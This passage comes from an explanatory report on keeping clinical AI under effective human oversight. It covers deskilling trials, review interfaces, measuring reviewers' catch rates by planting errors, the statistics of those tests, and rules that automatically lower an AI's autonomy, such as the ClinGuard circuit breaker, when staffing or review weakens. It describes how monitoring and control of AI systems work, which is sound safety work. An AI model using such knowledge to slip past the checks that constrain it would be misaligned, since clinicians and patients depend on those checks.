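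A larger prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes an effect as large as the Polish one (0.69).

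The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, where the Polish doctors may have lost most of their detection. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. When a hospital's software fails for an afternoon, its doctors are more like the Polish doctors, because they will have used AI the day before.

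### Changes to the screen

Asking reviewers to form a view before seeing the AI's failed in the heart-sound experiment. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests why a first opinion may not hold. Radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their stated confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A hospital might do better to require reviewers to name a finding in the record before changing their first answer, though neither study tested such a rule.

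There are other reasons to ask doctors for first answers on a sample of cases. These answers let the hospital count how often doctors and the AI disagree, and Schlicker and colleagues think that giving them may help preserve doctors' skill.

Schlicker and colleagues also recommend showing reviewers how uncertain the AI is, but did not test this. A general warning seems to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. Unlike a general warning, a confidence score for each output could show reviewers which answers to doubt. But some AI systems assign full confidence to wrong answers, which would make those answers more persuasive. Withholding inaccurate predictions did not significantly improve treatment accuracy in the earlier trial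 on respiratory failure.

There is a stronger case for linking each of the AI's statements to its source in the record. People defer to an AI more often when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and a link makes checking easier. A link also lets the doctor read the original laboratory result, whereas *Augmentation or erosion* warns that an AI's explanations of its own answers can raise trust without helping doctors tell right answers from wrong ones.

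The closest test, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), studied ten therapists who audited mental health notes against 13 criteria for Headway, a US network of mental health providers. After the company added AI verdicts, each with a short rationale citing text from the note, mean review time fell from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes. The share of criteria that auditors marked as passed rose by only about 2% on average, but changes for individual auditors ranged from -35% to +35%. The largest changes came on criteria where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time.

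The auditors may have found evidence they used to miss, or they may have copied the AI. McLeod and colleagues did not have experts recheck the notes, so we can't tell which happened. They also introduced the AI's verdict and the cited text together, and no group saw only the text. A hospital that wants independent checking should probably show reviewers the source without the AI's verdict.

Links don't reveal omissions, because a missing blood thinner has no sentence to click on. Ordinary software can help by comparing the medicines on admission, in the current chart and in the drafted summary, and highlighting every difference. This comparison should follow fixed rules, since an AI that left a drug out of the summary might leave it out of the comparison too. Reviewers may also miss errors that aren't highlighted, as readers in the eye-tracking study often missed cancers that the AI had not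 marked. The list of differences should therefore cover one kind of fact completely, such as medicines, and state what it leaves out. None of the trials above tested such a list.

### Changes to the work

Rotation and breaks address the loss of vigilance directly, but the experiments above did not test them either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) offers some insight into why checking becomes tedious. Experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. The participants weren't clinicians, and their preferences don't show which method catches more errors.

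Breaks probably matter most for people who review continuously, such as a radiologist with a long worklist or a remote monitoring nurse. A five-minute break every hour would take up 40 minutes of that nurse's eight-hour shift. The invented hospital's response nurses would gain less from breaks because they already review alerts at intervals between other duties. Rotating the work among ward doctors has another drawback, which is that a doctor who takes over a colleague's summaries doesn't know the patients.

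Evidence is mixed on whether regular practice without AI preserves doctors' unaided detection. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, but their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the decline, working without it about half the time was not enough to prevent the decline. In Norway, unaided detection was close to its earlier level after doctors had stopped using AI. Neither study compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who had none.

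AI may also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. With so few doctors, differences in individual talent could explain the result.

Practising without AI can also put patients at risk. A randomised trial that *Augmentation or erosion* cites found adenomas in 54.8% of colonoscopies with AI and 40.4% without it. If a hospital's own results show a similar benefit, its doctors should practise on recorded videos before they switch the AI off for real patients. Writing a discharge summary without AI is less risky because the doctor has the full record and can take her time.

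### Fitting the remedies into 15 minutes

The ward physicians in the hypothetical hospital have 15 minutes of review time left each day for anything new after they check summaries and orders and search for missing blood tests.

| Remedy (illustrative) | How the ward would use it | Extra minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| First opinion | One minute to note key medicines and follow-up before opening each of 60 drafts | 60 |
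| Uncertainty marks | Ten seconds per draft | 10 |
| Source links | Replace searching the record for the riskiest statements | None |
| List of medicine differences | Replaces comparing the lists by eye | None |
| Shorter sessions | One extra two-minute return to review for each of ten doctors | 20 |
| AI course | 20 hours for each of ten doctors, spread over a year | 33 |
| Practice without AI | Six summaries written by hand, at six minutes each instead of four to check a draft | 12 |

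The hospital adopts the links and the list of medicine differences, which should fit within the four minutes it already allows per summary. It should still time them, because a doctor who opens 20 links at ten seconds each has only 40 seconds left to read the draft. It also sets aside the 12 minutes for practice. The software still drafts those six summaries but hides each draft until the doctor has finished her own. She then spends half a minute comparing the two to see what the AI tends to leave out and what she missed.

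This uses all 15 minutes. When a doctor is off sick, the others skip the practice, because it mainly protects future patients, while the remaining drafts are about patients going home that day.

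## Test whether the review catches errors

The invented hospital's ward doctors now have source links and a list of medicine differences, and they sign all 60 discharge summaries every day. The hospital still doesn't know how many wrong summaries they stop. A signature shows that a named doctor accepted the text, but she may not have compared it with the record. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI scribes, warns against confusing formal responsibility for a note with effective oversight, because omissions and changes of emphasis are often hard to spot from the text alone. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of signatures doesn't measure.

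### An insurer's 1.2 seconds per case

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna handled some claims. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed off the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50 refusals.

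The totals for individual doctors were revealing even without the timings. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At a minute each, that would have taken about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. A hospital can do the same calculation by multiplying the number of outputs a clinician signed by the shortest believable review time, then comparing the result with the hours she worked.

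Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. When patients sued, Cigna described the process as a standard review similar to those of other insurers, according to Healthcare Dive. Cigna is not a hospital, and its doctors were deciding on payment, so the case doesn't show how fast ward doctors sign AI drafts. It is relevant here because a few columns in a spreadsheet were enough to raise the question of whether doctors were examining the claims.

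Cigna's doctors also received a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared these cases. If a hospital ranks its reviewers by speed, they will probably sign off faster.

### What hospitals check after launch

Evidence on how many hospitals monitor their clinicians' review is thin and mostly indirect. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring of the tools. But a hospital could track a tool's accuracy closely without knowing whether its radiologists notice the tool's mistakes.

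*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review, which makes the claim hard to check. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when software goes live, but the count doesn't support that, because the published studies may have left out arrangements that existed. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments and none had such a mechanism, up to 22% of all deployments could still have one.

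*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively scored how ready two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service had been at launch. Paperwork on data protection and purchasing was relatively complete, but plans for monitoring and stopping the system were less complete. The researchers didn't test whether different raters would give the same scores. Hospitals that want to do better have little to guide them, because the evidence on specific monitoring methods is sparse and heterogeneous, according to Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*.

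### What the ordinary records can and can't tell

The share of outputs that clinicians open is the easiest measure to collect. A low share shows that many outputs were not reviewed, but a high share is weak evidence of review, because doctors have to open a summary to sign it and some software counts an item as opened when it appears in a preview. Who opened the output also matters. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends monitoring whether outputs reach the right professional and whether alerts lead to completed follow-up.

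The time a summary stays open is more informative when the hospital compares it with the minimum time needed to read the text. A 300-word summary takes 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a doctor who signs it after 20 seconds can't have read it all. A longer time doesn't prove that she read it, because the window can stay open while she answers the phone, and anyone who knows about the measure can leave it open on purpose. Averages are especially misleading. If a doctor signs nine summaries in 20 seconds each and leaves a tenth open for 37 minutes over lunch, her average is exactly the four minutes in the hospital's budget. The hospital should count the summaries signed in less than the minimum time.

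The hospital should look at the slowest tenth of responses to alerts. Suppose nurses answer 17 of 20 alerts in five minutes and the other three in an hour. The median is five minutes, but the slowest tenth took an hour. If nobody answers those three, many reports will drop them because they have no response time, and the slowest tenth will also seem to take five minutes. Unanswered alerts therefore have to count as the longest waits. Staff can also improve the figure by tapping "acknowledge" on a phone and going back to what they were doing, so the hospital should also measure the time to the next clinical action.

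Edit counts show that reviewers changed the drafts, but a corrected comma counts the same as a corrected dose unless someone classifies the changes. A low count may also mean that the drafts were good, and setting a target for edits will lead to more trivial ones. Edit counts also can't reveal what both the AI and the doctor left out. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write or dictate their own short version of about one note in 20 before they read the AI's, which brings out omissions that routine review tends to miss. The invented hospital already does this with the six summaries a day that its doctors write by hand, and it should keep the comparisons as data.

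As with drug alerts, an override rate means little until someone has judged which overrides were right. Someone also needs to check a sample of accepted outputs, because those contain the errors that clinicians missed. According to *Validation is not enough*, outcomes for the Epic sepsis model take hours to days to arrive for a transfer to intensive care, but days to weeks for a sepsis diagnosis that depends on coding or chart review. If the hospital judges too early, some dismissals will look harmless when they weren't. A correct alert can also look false if the patient gets antibiotics and never becomes ill enough to confirm it.

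Whoever judges a review should be independent of the first reviewer. In the Cigna case, a patient who was himself a doctor appealed Cigna's refusal to cover a $350 blood test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer then overturned it, seven months after the test.

All these measures are substitutes for the catch rate, which a hospital can't calculate from ordinary work because nobody knows how many outputs were wrong. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 39 of 100 errors. If staff report only one of the 61 missed errors, the hospital will count 39 catches and one miss, and believe its catch rate is 98%. Complaints have the same weakness. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that a congressional committee chair saw the high rate of successful appeals against Cigna's decisions as a sign of wrongful refusals. She may have been right, but Cigna expected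 only 5% of patients to appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

The hospital could recheck a random sample of signed summaries to find errors the reviewers missed. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, it would have to recheck about 1,000 summaries to get 50 whose drafts had one. A doctor who doesn't know the patients would need 11 minutes for each summary, or 183 hours in total, and would still miss some errors. If 0.5% of drafts had a serious error, getting the same 50 would take ten times as long.

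### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security uses a quicker method called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. The screener either raises the alarm or lets the bag through, and a message then tells her it was a test. Since the employer knows how many threats the software inserted, it can calculate the share that screeners found.

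Researchers have used the same idea with clinicians in simulations, including the experiments with wrong message drafts and failing heart-sound software. Those participants had no ward to look after, so their results don't tell a hospital whether planted errors would improve review in daily work or disrupt it. A hospital that adopts the method should treat it as a trial and start with one kind of output. For discharge summaries, it could work like this:

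1. A pharmacist and a ward doctor collect mistakes from incident reports and from drafts that doctors have corrected. They keep those that are clearly wrong, could harm a patient and are discoverable from the record, and they include omissions.
2. They build a simulated patient around each mistake, or use an old record with the identity removed. The record sits in a part of the system that can't send anything to the pharmacy, the laboratory, the family doctor or the billing office. The hospital also keeps it out of the data it uses to retrain or evaluate the AI.
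3. They set the stop. When a doctor signs the summary, the software intercepts it. A named supervisor watches each test and withdraws it if the ward has an emergency. The team tries the stop on an empty test ward before any working doctor sees a case.
4. The hospital tells staff and their representatives that tests will take place over the coming months, explains why, and promises that managers won't see results by name. It doesn't announce the dates.
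5. The summary arrives in the ordinary queue, on busy days as well as quiet ones.
6. As soon as the doctor signs or rejects it, the screen tells her it was a test and shows her the error.
7. For each error that got through, the team records which of the four parts of review failed: seeing the output, having time, recognising the error or acting soon enough.

These records let the hospital replace the guesses in its catch-rate calculation with measurements. They also help the hospital choose a remedy, since training won't help if clinicians opened the summaries too late. *A Relational Framework* advises that investigators of real incidents should likewise reconstruct the whole pathway, not only ask whether the model was right.

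A doctor who rejects every draft would have a perfect catch rate, so the team also measures how often reviewers changed correct statements into wrong ones. It does this with a sample of real summaries from the same weeks. Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" only for oversight that corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, which is harder than detecting errors.

A ward doctor knows her patients, so a stranger's summary will make her suspicious. The invented hospital therefore gives the simulated patients to doctors covering for colleagues, who often sign for people they haven't met. The result applies to doctors providing cover, and a doctor who has looked after a patient all week may well do better. Planting errors in real patients' drafts would be more realistic, but the doctor might tell the patient the false dose before signing.

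### Deception, extra work and artificial errors

Some clinicians will feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Advance notice removes part of the deception, and immediate feedback keeps it short. Reporting scores by name would justify their resentment and wouldn't be informative. With 50 tests spread across ten doctors, each doctor gets five, and the true catch rate of a doctor who catches four could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. A ward doctor checks about six summaries a day, whereas an airport screener sees hundreds of bags in a shift, enough for her employer to learn something about her individual performance.

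Testing also takes time, and the ward doctors have already committed all 300 of their review minutes. A thorough check of a summary for a patient the doctor doesn't know takes about 11 minutes. To make room for one planted summary a day for 50 days, the hospital drops five of the six summaries that doctors write by hand for practice, which frees 12.5 minutes a day. The whole test takes about nine hours of doctors' time, a twentieth of what rechecking 1,000 summaries would take.

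Planted alerts carry a more serious danger, because a nurse who knows about the tests may mistake a real alert for a fake one and finish what she is doing first. The hospital can limit this risk by keeping planted alerts rare, requiring staff to treat every alert as real, and comparing how quickly staff respond to real alerts before and during the test period. If responses to real alerts slow down, the hospital should stop the tests.

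Planted errors can make the catch rate look too high or too low if their mix differs from that of the AI's real errors. Suppose 30 of the 50 planted errors concern medicines, which the new list of medicine differences makes easy to spot. Doctors catch 28 of these but only 12 of the 20 others, such as a missing follow-up appointment, so they catch 40 out of 50, or 80%. If only 30% of the AI's real errors concern medicines, the expected catch rate is 0.3 × 93% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 70%. The hospital should either match its planted errors to the real mix or reweight the catch rate in this way.

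Planting errors also makes errors more common. If 0.5% of the 60 daily drafts are seriously wrong, doctors see about one real error every three days, and planting one each day more than quadruples the number they see. People look harder when they expect to find something, so the test may overstate how well doctors catch errors in months without tests. A hospital could treat this extra vigilance as a benefit and keep testing permanently at a low rate.

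### What 40 out of 50 means

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, but another 50 tests would probably give a different number. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors caught, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval is 67% to 89%.

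| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

If a hospital requires a catch rate of at least 70%, catching 40 out of 50 errors doesn't show that it meets the requirement, because a true rate of 67% is still plausible. Catching 80 out of 100 is just enough. Going from 100 tests to 200 narrows the range of plausible rates by only about five percentage points, so most hospitals would do better to use the second hundred on a different shift or system.

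The formula assumes the 50 tests are independent, but five tests on the same doctor are not fully independent, because a careful doctor tends to catch most of the errors and a hurried doctor tends to miss several. If results from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1, the 50 tests give about as much information as 50 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.1), or 36, independent tests, and the range widens to 64% to 90%.

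### Nights need their own sample

The ward doctors check summaries by day, but the response nurses answer deterioration alerts around the clock. To test the nurses, the hospital sends them an alert about a simulated patient in an empty bed. The alert includes a recommendation that contradicts the patient's record, such as a large volume of fluid for someone on dialysis. An instructor waits at the bedside and ends the test before anyone opens a drug cupboard. Because instructors mostly work days, only 10 of the first 50 tests take place at night.

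| Shift (illustrative) | Planted alerts | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and evening | 40 | 36 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| Night | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| All | 50 | 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |

Most committees would find the overall figure reassuring, but at night reviewers missed more than half the errors. The ten night tests suggest a real difference, since the two ranges don't overlap, but they give only a very rough estimate of the night rate. If the nurses had caught seven of the ten, the hospital couldn't have told whether nights were worse. The hospital needs about 50 night tests to estimate the night rate as precisely as the overall rate, which takes about six months at two tests a week.

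A night test also has to keep the conditions that make nights hard. If an extra nurse helps with the test, the hospital is measuring a better-staffed shift than the one patients get. The extra nurse should only stand by for real alerts that arrive during the ten minutes. The hospital should test weekends the same way if different people cover them.

### Drills without the AI or without the reviewer

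Planted errors test whether people notice a wrong output. Hospitals also need to know what happens when the AI produces no output, or when nobody is available to review it. Gaube and colleagues call the first case handover, in which people take over from a failed system, and they note that people need enough awareness of the situation to do so safely.

If the invented hospital's AI were out for a day, doctors would have to write 60 summaries at six minutes each and place 120 blood-test orders, assuming a minute each. That is 480 minutes of work in a day with 300 minutes available, so the present rota can't cover a full day's outage. The first drill therefore switches the AI off for two hours on one ward, with an extra doctor. Observers note whether staff can find the old order forms, whether any blood tests go missing, and how late the last patient leaves.

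Switching off deterioration alerts is riskier, because a real patient may need one. In the drill, the software keeps running but sends its alerts only to a supervisor, who phones the ward at once if a patient triggers one. The hospital measures how long the staff take to notice that the alerts have stopped. They may not notice at all, because at 16.6 alerts a day, about 6% of four-hour periods pass without an alert, so silence on a quiet night looks normal. The remedy is a regular signal that the system is working, with an alarm when the signal stops.

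To test what happens when a reviewer is absent, the supervisor asks the response nurse to ignore her phone, redirects her real alerts to a colleague, and sends her a planted one. The team records whether the software called the deputy and then the intensive care doctor on time, whether the right person got each call, and when somebody reached the bed. Such drills are good at finding a wrong phone number or a deputy who didn't know she was on the rota, but poor at measuring rarer failures. If the chain of calls fails on one night in five, five drills have a 67% chance of exposing the problem and ten have an 89% chance.

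Before each test or drill, the hospital should write down what result would count as a failure. Otherwise, people can easily explain away a missed alert by saying that the ward was unusually busy that night, even though busy nights were the reason for testing.

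## Reduce what the AI may do when review is weakened

In tests at the invented hospital, night nurses caught only four of ten planted errors. A committee that permits an AI system to act with little supervision assumes that enough staff will check the system's outputs quickly and well enough. When staffing, speed or catch rate falls below what the committee assumed, review becomes a degraded fallback, and the permission should lapse.

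If the AI's permission lapses automatically when review weakens, nobody has to withdraw it at a bad moment. When two doctors call in sick on a Saturday, for example, the committee won't meet to withdraw it before Monday. The invented hospital's approval therefore lets the blood-test agent place unflagged orders only while doctors check the flagged ones before each blood round. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats autonomy as "a bounded, revocable permission".

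### Levels of autonomy for the blood-test agent

The hospital defines autonomy separately for each task, because the same software might safely suggest a blood test but not change a drug dose. It defines five levels of autonomy for the 120 daily blood-test orders.

| Level (illustrative) | What the agent does | What doctors do | Doctor minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Silent | Drafts orders that the ward doesn't see | Write all 120 orders | 180 |
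| 1. Information | Lists recent results and overdue tests | Write all 120 orders | Up to 180 |
| 2. Proposal | Drafts orders | Approve all 120 | 120 |
| 3. Supervised action | Places the 90 unflagged orders | Check 30 flagged orders and a sample of 5 | 35 |
| 4. Acting alone | Places all 120 orders | Check a sample of 5 afterwards | 5 |

The agent normally works at level 3. The table allows 1.5 minutes for a doctor to write an order, which is more cautious than the one minute in the hospital's outage plan.

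Doctors have more work when the agent has less autonomy, so restricting the agent when they are short of time can weaken review further. Suppose two of the ten ward doctors are off sick, so the others have 240 minutes for 275 minutes of review. A worried manager might ask doctors to approve every order, which would move the agent to level 2. The work would rise to 360 minutes and the shortfall from 35 minutes to 120. At level 1, the shortfall could reach 180 minutes. Doctors would probably make up the time by signing discharge summaries faster, so a rule meant to prevent wrong blood tests could lead them to miss more errors in medicine lists.

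Each system therefore needs a safe state, a reduced mode of working that the hospital chooses in advance and that the staff on duty can sustain. The AI might cover fewer patients or take fewer kinds of action. Its outputs might wait until someone can review them, if the delay is harmless. The hospital might also replace the AI with a standing procedure or shut it down. Before choosing an option, the hospital should count the staff minutes that option needs, as it does for normal working.

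### When the response nurses have only 90 minutes

Suppose a flu outbreak keeps the invented hospital's response nurses busy with other emergencies. Each nurse then has 30 minutes per shift for alerts instead of 60, so the daily total falls from 180 minutes to 90. At ten minutes per alert, they can review nine of the usual 16.6 alerts a day.

| Choice with 90 minutes (illustrative) | Alerts a day | Minutes needed | Deteriorating patients found |
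|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the usual threshold, review at random | 16.6 | 166 | 2.6 |
| Use a stricter threshold | 7.5 | 75 | 3.6 |
| Keep the usual threshold on higher-risk wards only | 9.4 | 94 | 3.4 |
| Switch the alerts off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter threshold has a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.99. With it, nurses find 3.6 of the day's eight deteriorating patients, compared with 4.8 when they have 180 minutes. This is the best of the four choices, but it depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.98, the software would send 11.4 alerts and nurses would find about 2.8 of the patients. The hospital should therefore work out the threshold from its own records before it needs to use it.

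The 15 spare minutes don't guarantee that every alert gets an answer. If alerts arrive at random, about a quarter of shifts will get more than the three a nurse can review, and the deputy has to take the rest.

Covering fewer patients does almost as well in this example because the hospital chooses wards that hold half the patients but six of the eight who deteriorate each day. If deterioration were spread evenly, the nurses would find only 2.4 patients. An advantage of limiting alerts by ward is that staff on the other wards know they have no alerts and can watch their patients more closely. With a stricter threshold, every ward still gets some alerts, and staff may not realise how many alerts they are no longer getting.

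Ordinary nursing observations have to catch the 1.2 patients a day whom the stricter threshold leaves out. The software can help by putting the nine patients it would normally have flagged on a silent list, so that a bedside nurse takes one extra set of observations for each. This takes five minutes a patient, or 45 minutes a day across all the wards. The extra observations are less thorough than a full review and will miss some of the 1.2 patients.

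The flu outbreak may have left the wards short of nurses too. If nurses are already late with routine observations, the stricter threshold isn't safe, because nobody is covering the patients it no longer flags. A manager then has to bring in staff, move patients or stop admissions, because changing the software's settings won't help.

### When ward doctors are missing

The blood-test agent needs a safe state that uses few doctor minutes. Writing all 120 orders by hand takes 180 minutes, so senior doctors at the invented hospital prepare a standing schedule. The schedule gives patients in common situations set tests on set days, such as a kidney test every second day for someone taking a drug that can damage the kidneys.

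Suppose the schedule covers 100 of the 120 orders. Doctors write the other 20, which takes 30 minutes. The usual flags for the agent's low confidence or for replacing a test that a doctor had planned no longer apply. Adding 240 minutes for discharge summaries brings the total to 270, exactly what nine doctors have.

Under the schedule, some patients will get tests they don't need and others will miss tests they do need, because nobody has considered each patient individually. That may be acceptable for a few days but not for months. Dai and colleagues give simple rules a similar role in supply chains, where topping up stock to a fixed level, for example, can take over from a learning system.

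The schedule takes only five minutes less than normal working, so it isn't worth using when one doctor is missing. The nine remaining doctors have 270 minutes for 275 minutes of review, and they can make up the difference by checking that day's five sampled orders the next morning. When two doctors are missing, the summaries alone would take all 240 available minutes. Doctors could no longer be sure of checking the flagged orders in time, so the agent's permission lapses and the schedule applies.

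The ward is still 30 minutes short. It can't stop using the drafting tool, because writing 60 summaries at six minutes each would take 360 minutes. The hospital splits some summaries in two. Before the patient leaves, a doctor spends two minutes checking a page with the medicines, warning signs and follow-up appointments. She spends another two minutes the next day checking the account of the hospital stay. Doing this for 15 patients moves 30 minutes of work to the next day.

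Doctors have 25 minutes to spare on an ordinary day if they suspend their practice summaries and their search for missing tests. The work postponed on one bad day therefore takes just over a day to clear, but five bad days in a row leave 150 minutes of work, which takes six days. The hospital can keep postponing work only if it limits the backlog.

### Triggers for stepping down

An unfilled reviewer post is the easiest trigger to use, because the rota shows it before the shift starts. A backlog of alerts gives the next-earliest warning. If three alerts are waiting and each takes ten minutes, the next patient will wait half an hour, the invented hospital's limit for seeing a patient after an alert.

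A rule that restricts the AI when reviewers answer late needs to allow for chance. Suppose 5% of alerts normally get a late answer. On a shift with 5.5 alerts, the chance of two or more late answers is about 3%, so a rule that restricts the AI after two would be triggered by chance about every ten days. If review worsened and 30% of answers were late, the rule would be triggered on about half of shifts. Restricting the AI after one late answer would detect problems sooner, but would happen by chance on about a quarter of shifts. Dai and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds by weighing missed problems, false alarms, delays in detection and the work they create for reviewers.

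A low catch rate takes longest to detect because measuring it depends on planted errors. The invented hospital requires reviewers to catch 70% of these errors and acts if they fall below that over at least ten tests on one kind of shift. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 80% would still have a 12% chance of catching six or fewer out of ten, so some of these decisions will be false alarms. The hospital accepts that risk because the restriction is mild. On the affected shifts, the software shows the patient's score and the readings behind it but doesn't recommend treatment, so nurses have no wrong recommendations to catch and nothing extra to review.

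| State (illustrative) | Trigger | What the AI may do | Who decides | Before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Full rota and a catch rate of at least 70% | Send alerts at the usual threshold, place unflagged orders, draft summaries | AI committee | Not applicable |
| Strict alerts | Under 170 nurse minutes a day, two late answers in a shift, or three alerts waiting | Send only the highest-risk alerts | Software switches, senior nurse on duty confirms | Nine fully staffed shifts with no more than two late answers in all |
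| Standing schedule | Fewer than nine ward doctors, or flagged orders unchecked an hour before the blood round | Draft orders silently, draft summaries in two parts | Senior ward doctor on duty | Three fully staffed days, no backlog, and a check of 20 silent orders |
| Scores only | Catch rate below 70% on at least ten tests | Show scores and readings without recommending treatment | Committee's duty lead, within a day | Enough new tests to show a catch rate above 70% |
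| Shutdown | Nobody can answer alerts, or the software is faulty | Nothing that reaches patients or staff | Any senior nurse or doctor on duty | Repair, a week of silent running, and committee approval |

Shutting down an alert system can harm patients. In the randomised trial of 74 hospital units, patients were less likely to die in units that used a warning system. The invented hospital therefore shuts its alerts down only when nobody can answer them or they are wrong too often to use. It also tells every ward when it does this, because staff who think the alerts are still running may assume that no alert means their patients are stable.

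### Why restoring autonomy should take longer

The people on duty can restrict the AI immediately, but only the committee or a senior person can restore normal working, and only after a waiting period. If one good shift were enough to restore it, the alert threshold might change several times a week, and nurses wouldn't know which patients the software was monitoring. The waiting period also gives staff time to clear postponed work before ordinary review resumes.

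Evidence that review has recovered takes the longest to collect. If night nurses caught 27 of 30 new planted errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from 74% to 97%, enough to show a catch rate above 70%. At two tests a week, 30 tests take 15 weeks. If the nurses caught 80%, the hospital would need about 100 tests to show the same thing, which would take nearly a year. The hospital can test more often to shorten the wait, but it shouldn't relax the standard because staff want the AI's recommendations back.

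The AI may also have changed while it was restricted. Xu and colleagues recommend running a system silently before its first live use and recording how often clinicians would have disagreed with it. The same step makes sense before a restricted AI returns to use. In the invented hospital, doctors check 20 of the agent's silent orders before it may place real ones. Twenty correct orders would only rule out an error rate above about 14%, so the check can reveal a serious fault but can't confirm that the error rate is still the usual 2%.

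### Designs that nobody has yet tried on patients

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed automatic switch. ClinGuard is proposed software, developed mainly at Duke University, that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. It gives the agent one of three levels of autonomy. At Level 0 the agent drafts but doesn't act, at Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 the agent may carry out defined, low-risk administrative tasks itself. Each type of task in each hospital unit has its own level, so the agent can lose its autonomy on one ward and keep it on another.

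ClinGuard's "circuit breaker" automatically reduces what the AI may do after near misses, delays, unfair results for some groups of patients, or suspicious patterns of agreement. A single failure, such as a referral that nobody has acknowledged, can stop an action already in progress. To detect slower changes, the software adds up small departures from normal performance and raises an alarm when the total is too large to be chance. It also raises an alarm if the checking layer starts to approve everything. A hospital could test its human reviewers for the same pattern, since a doctor who approves 200 drafts in a row may have stopped reading them.

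But when the breaker trips, it sends the remaining work to people. ClinGuard's automatic controls acted in less than a millisecond in bench tests, but a doctor at the invented hospital needs a minute per order. If the breaker tripped with 60 orders left, the ward would have an hour of unplanned work. Wu and colleagues' triggers include delays and signs of alert fatigue, which are most likely when reviewers are already overloaded. The breaker would work better if it could put the orders on a standing schedule.

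Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on stored and synthetic patient records and do not claim that it makes care safer or reduces workload. They plan a randomised trial at Duke in which hospital units will start at Level 0 and move to Level 1. Because the plan stops at Level 1, the trial won't show what happens when an agent loses permission to act alone.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, April 2026) describes a staged-autonomy framework that also has three levels. The AI first only monitors and flags problems, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes limited actions in defined cases. It moves up a level only when there is evidence that it behaves reliably. The description of the levels doesn't include conditions for moving the AI back down, so a hospital would have to set those itself.

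Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that a system with many false positives can quickly overload human reviewers, and suggest having stronger AI models check doubtful cases first. This could reduce the number of cases people see, but the stronger models might also filter out some that a person should have seen.

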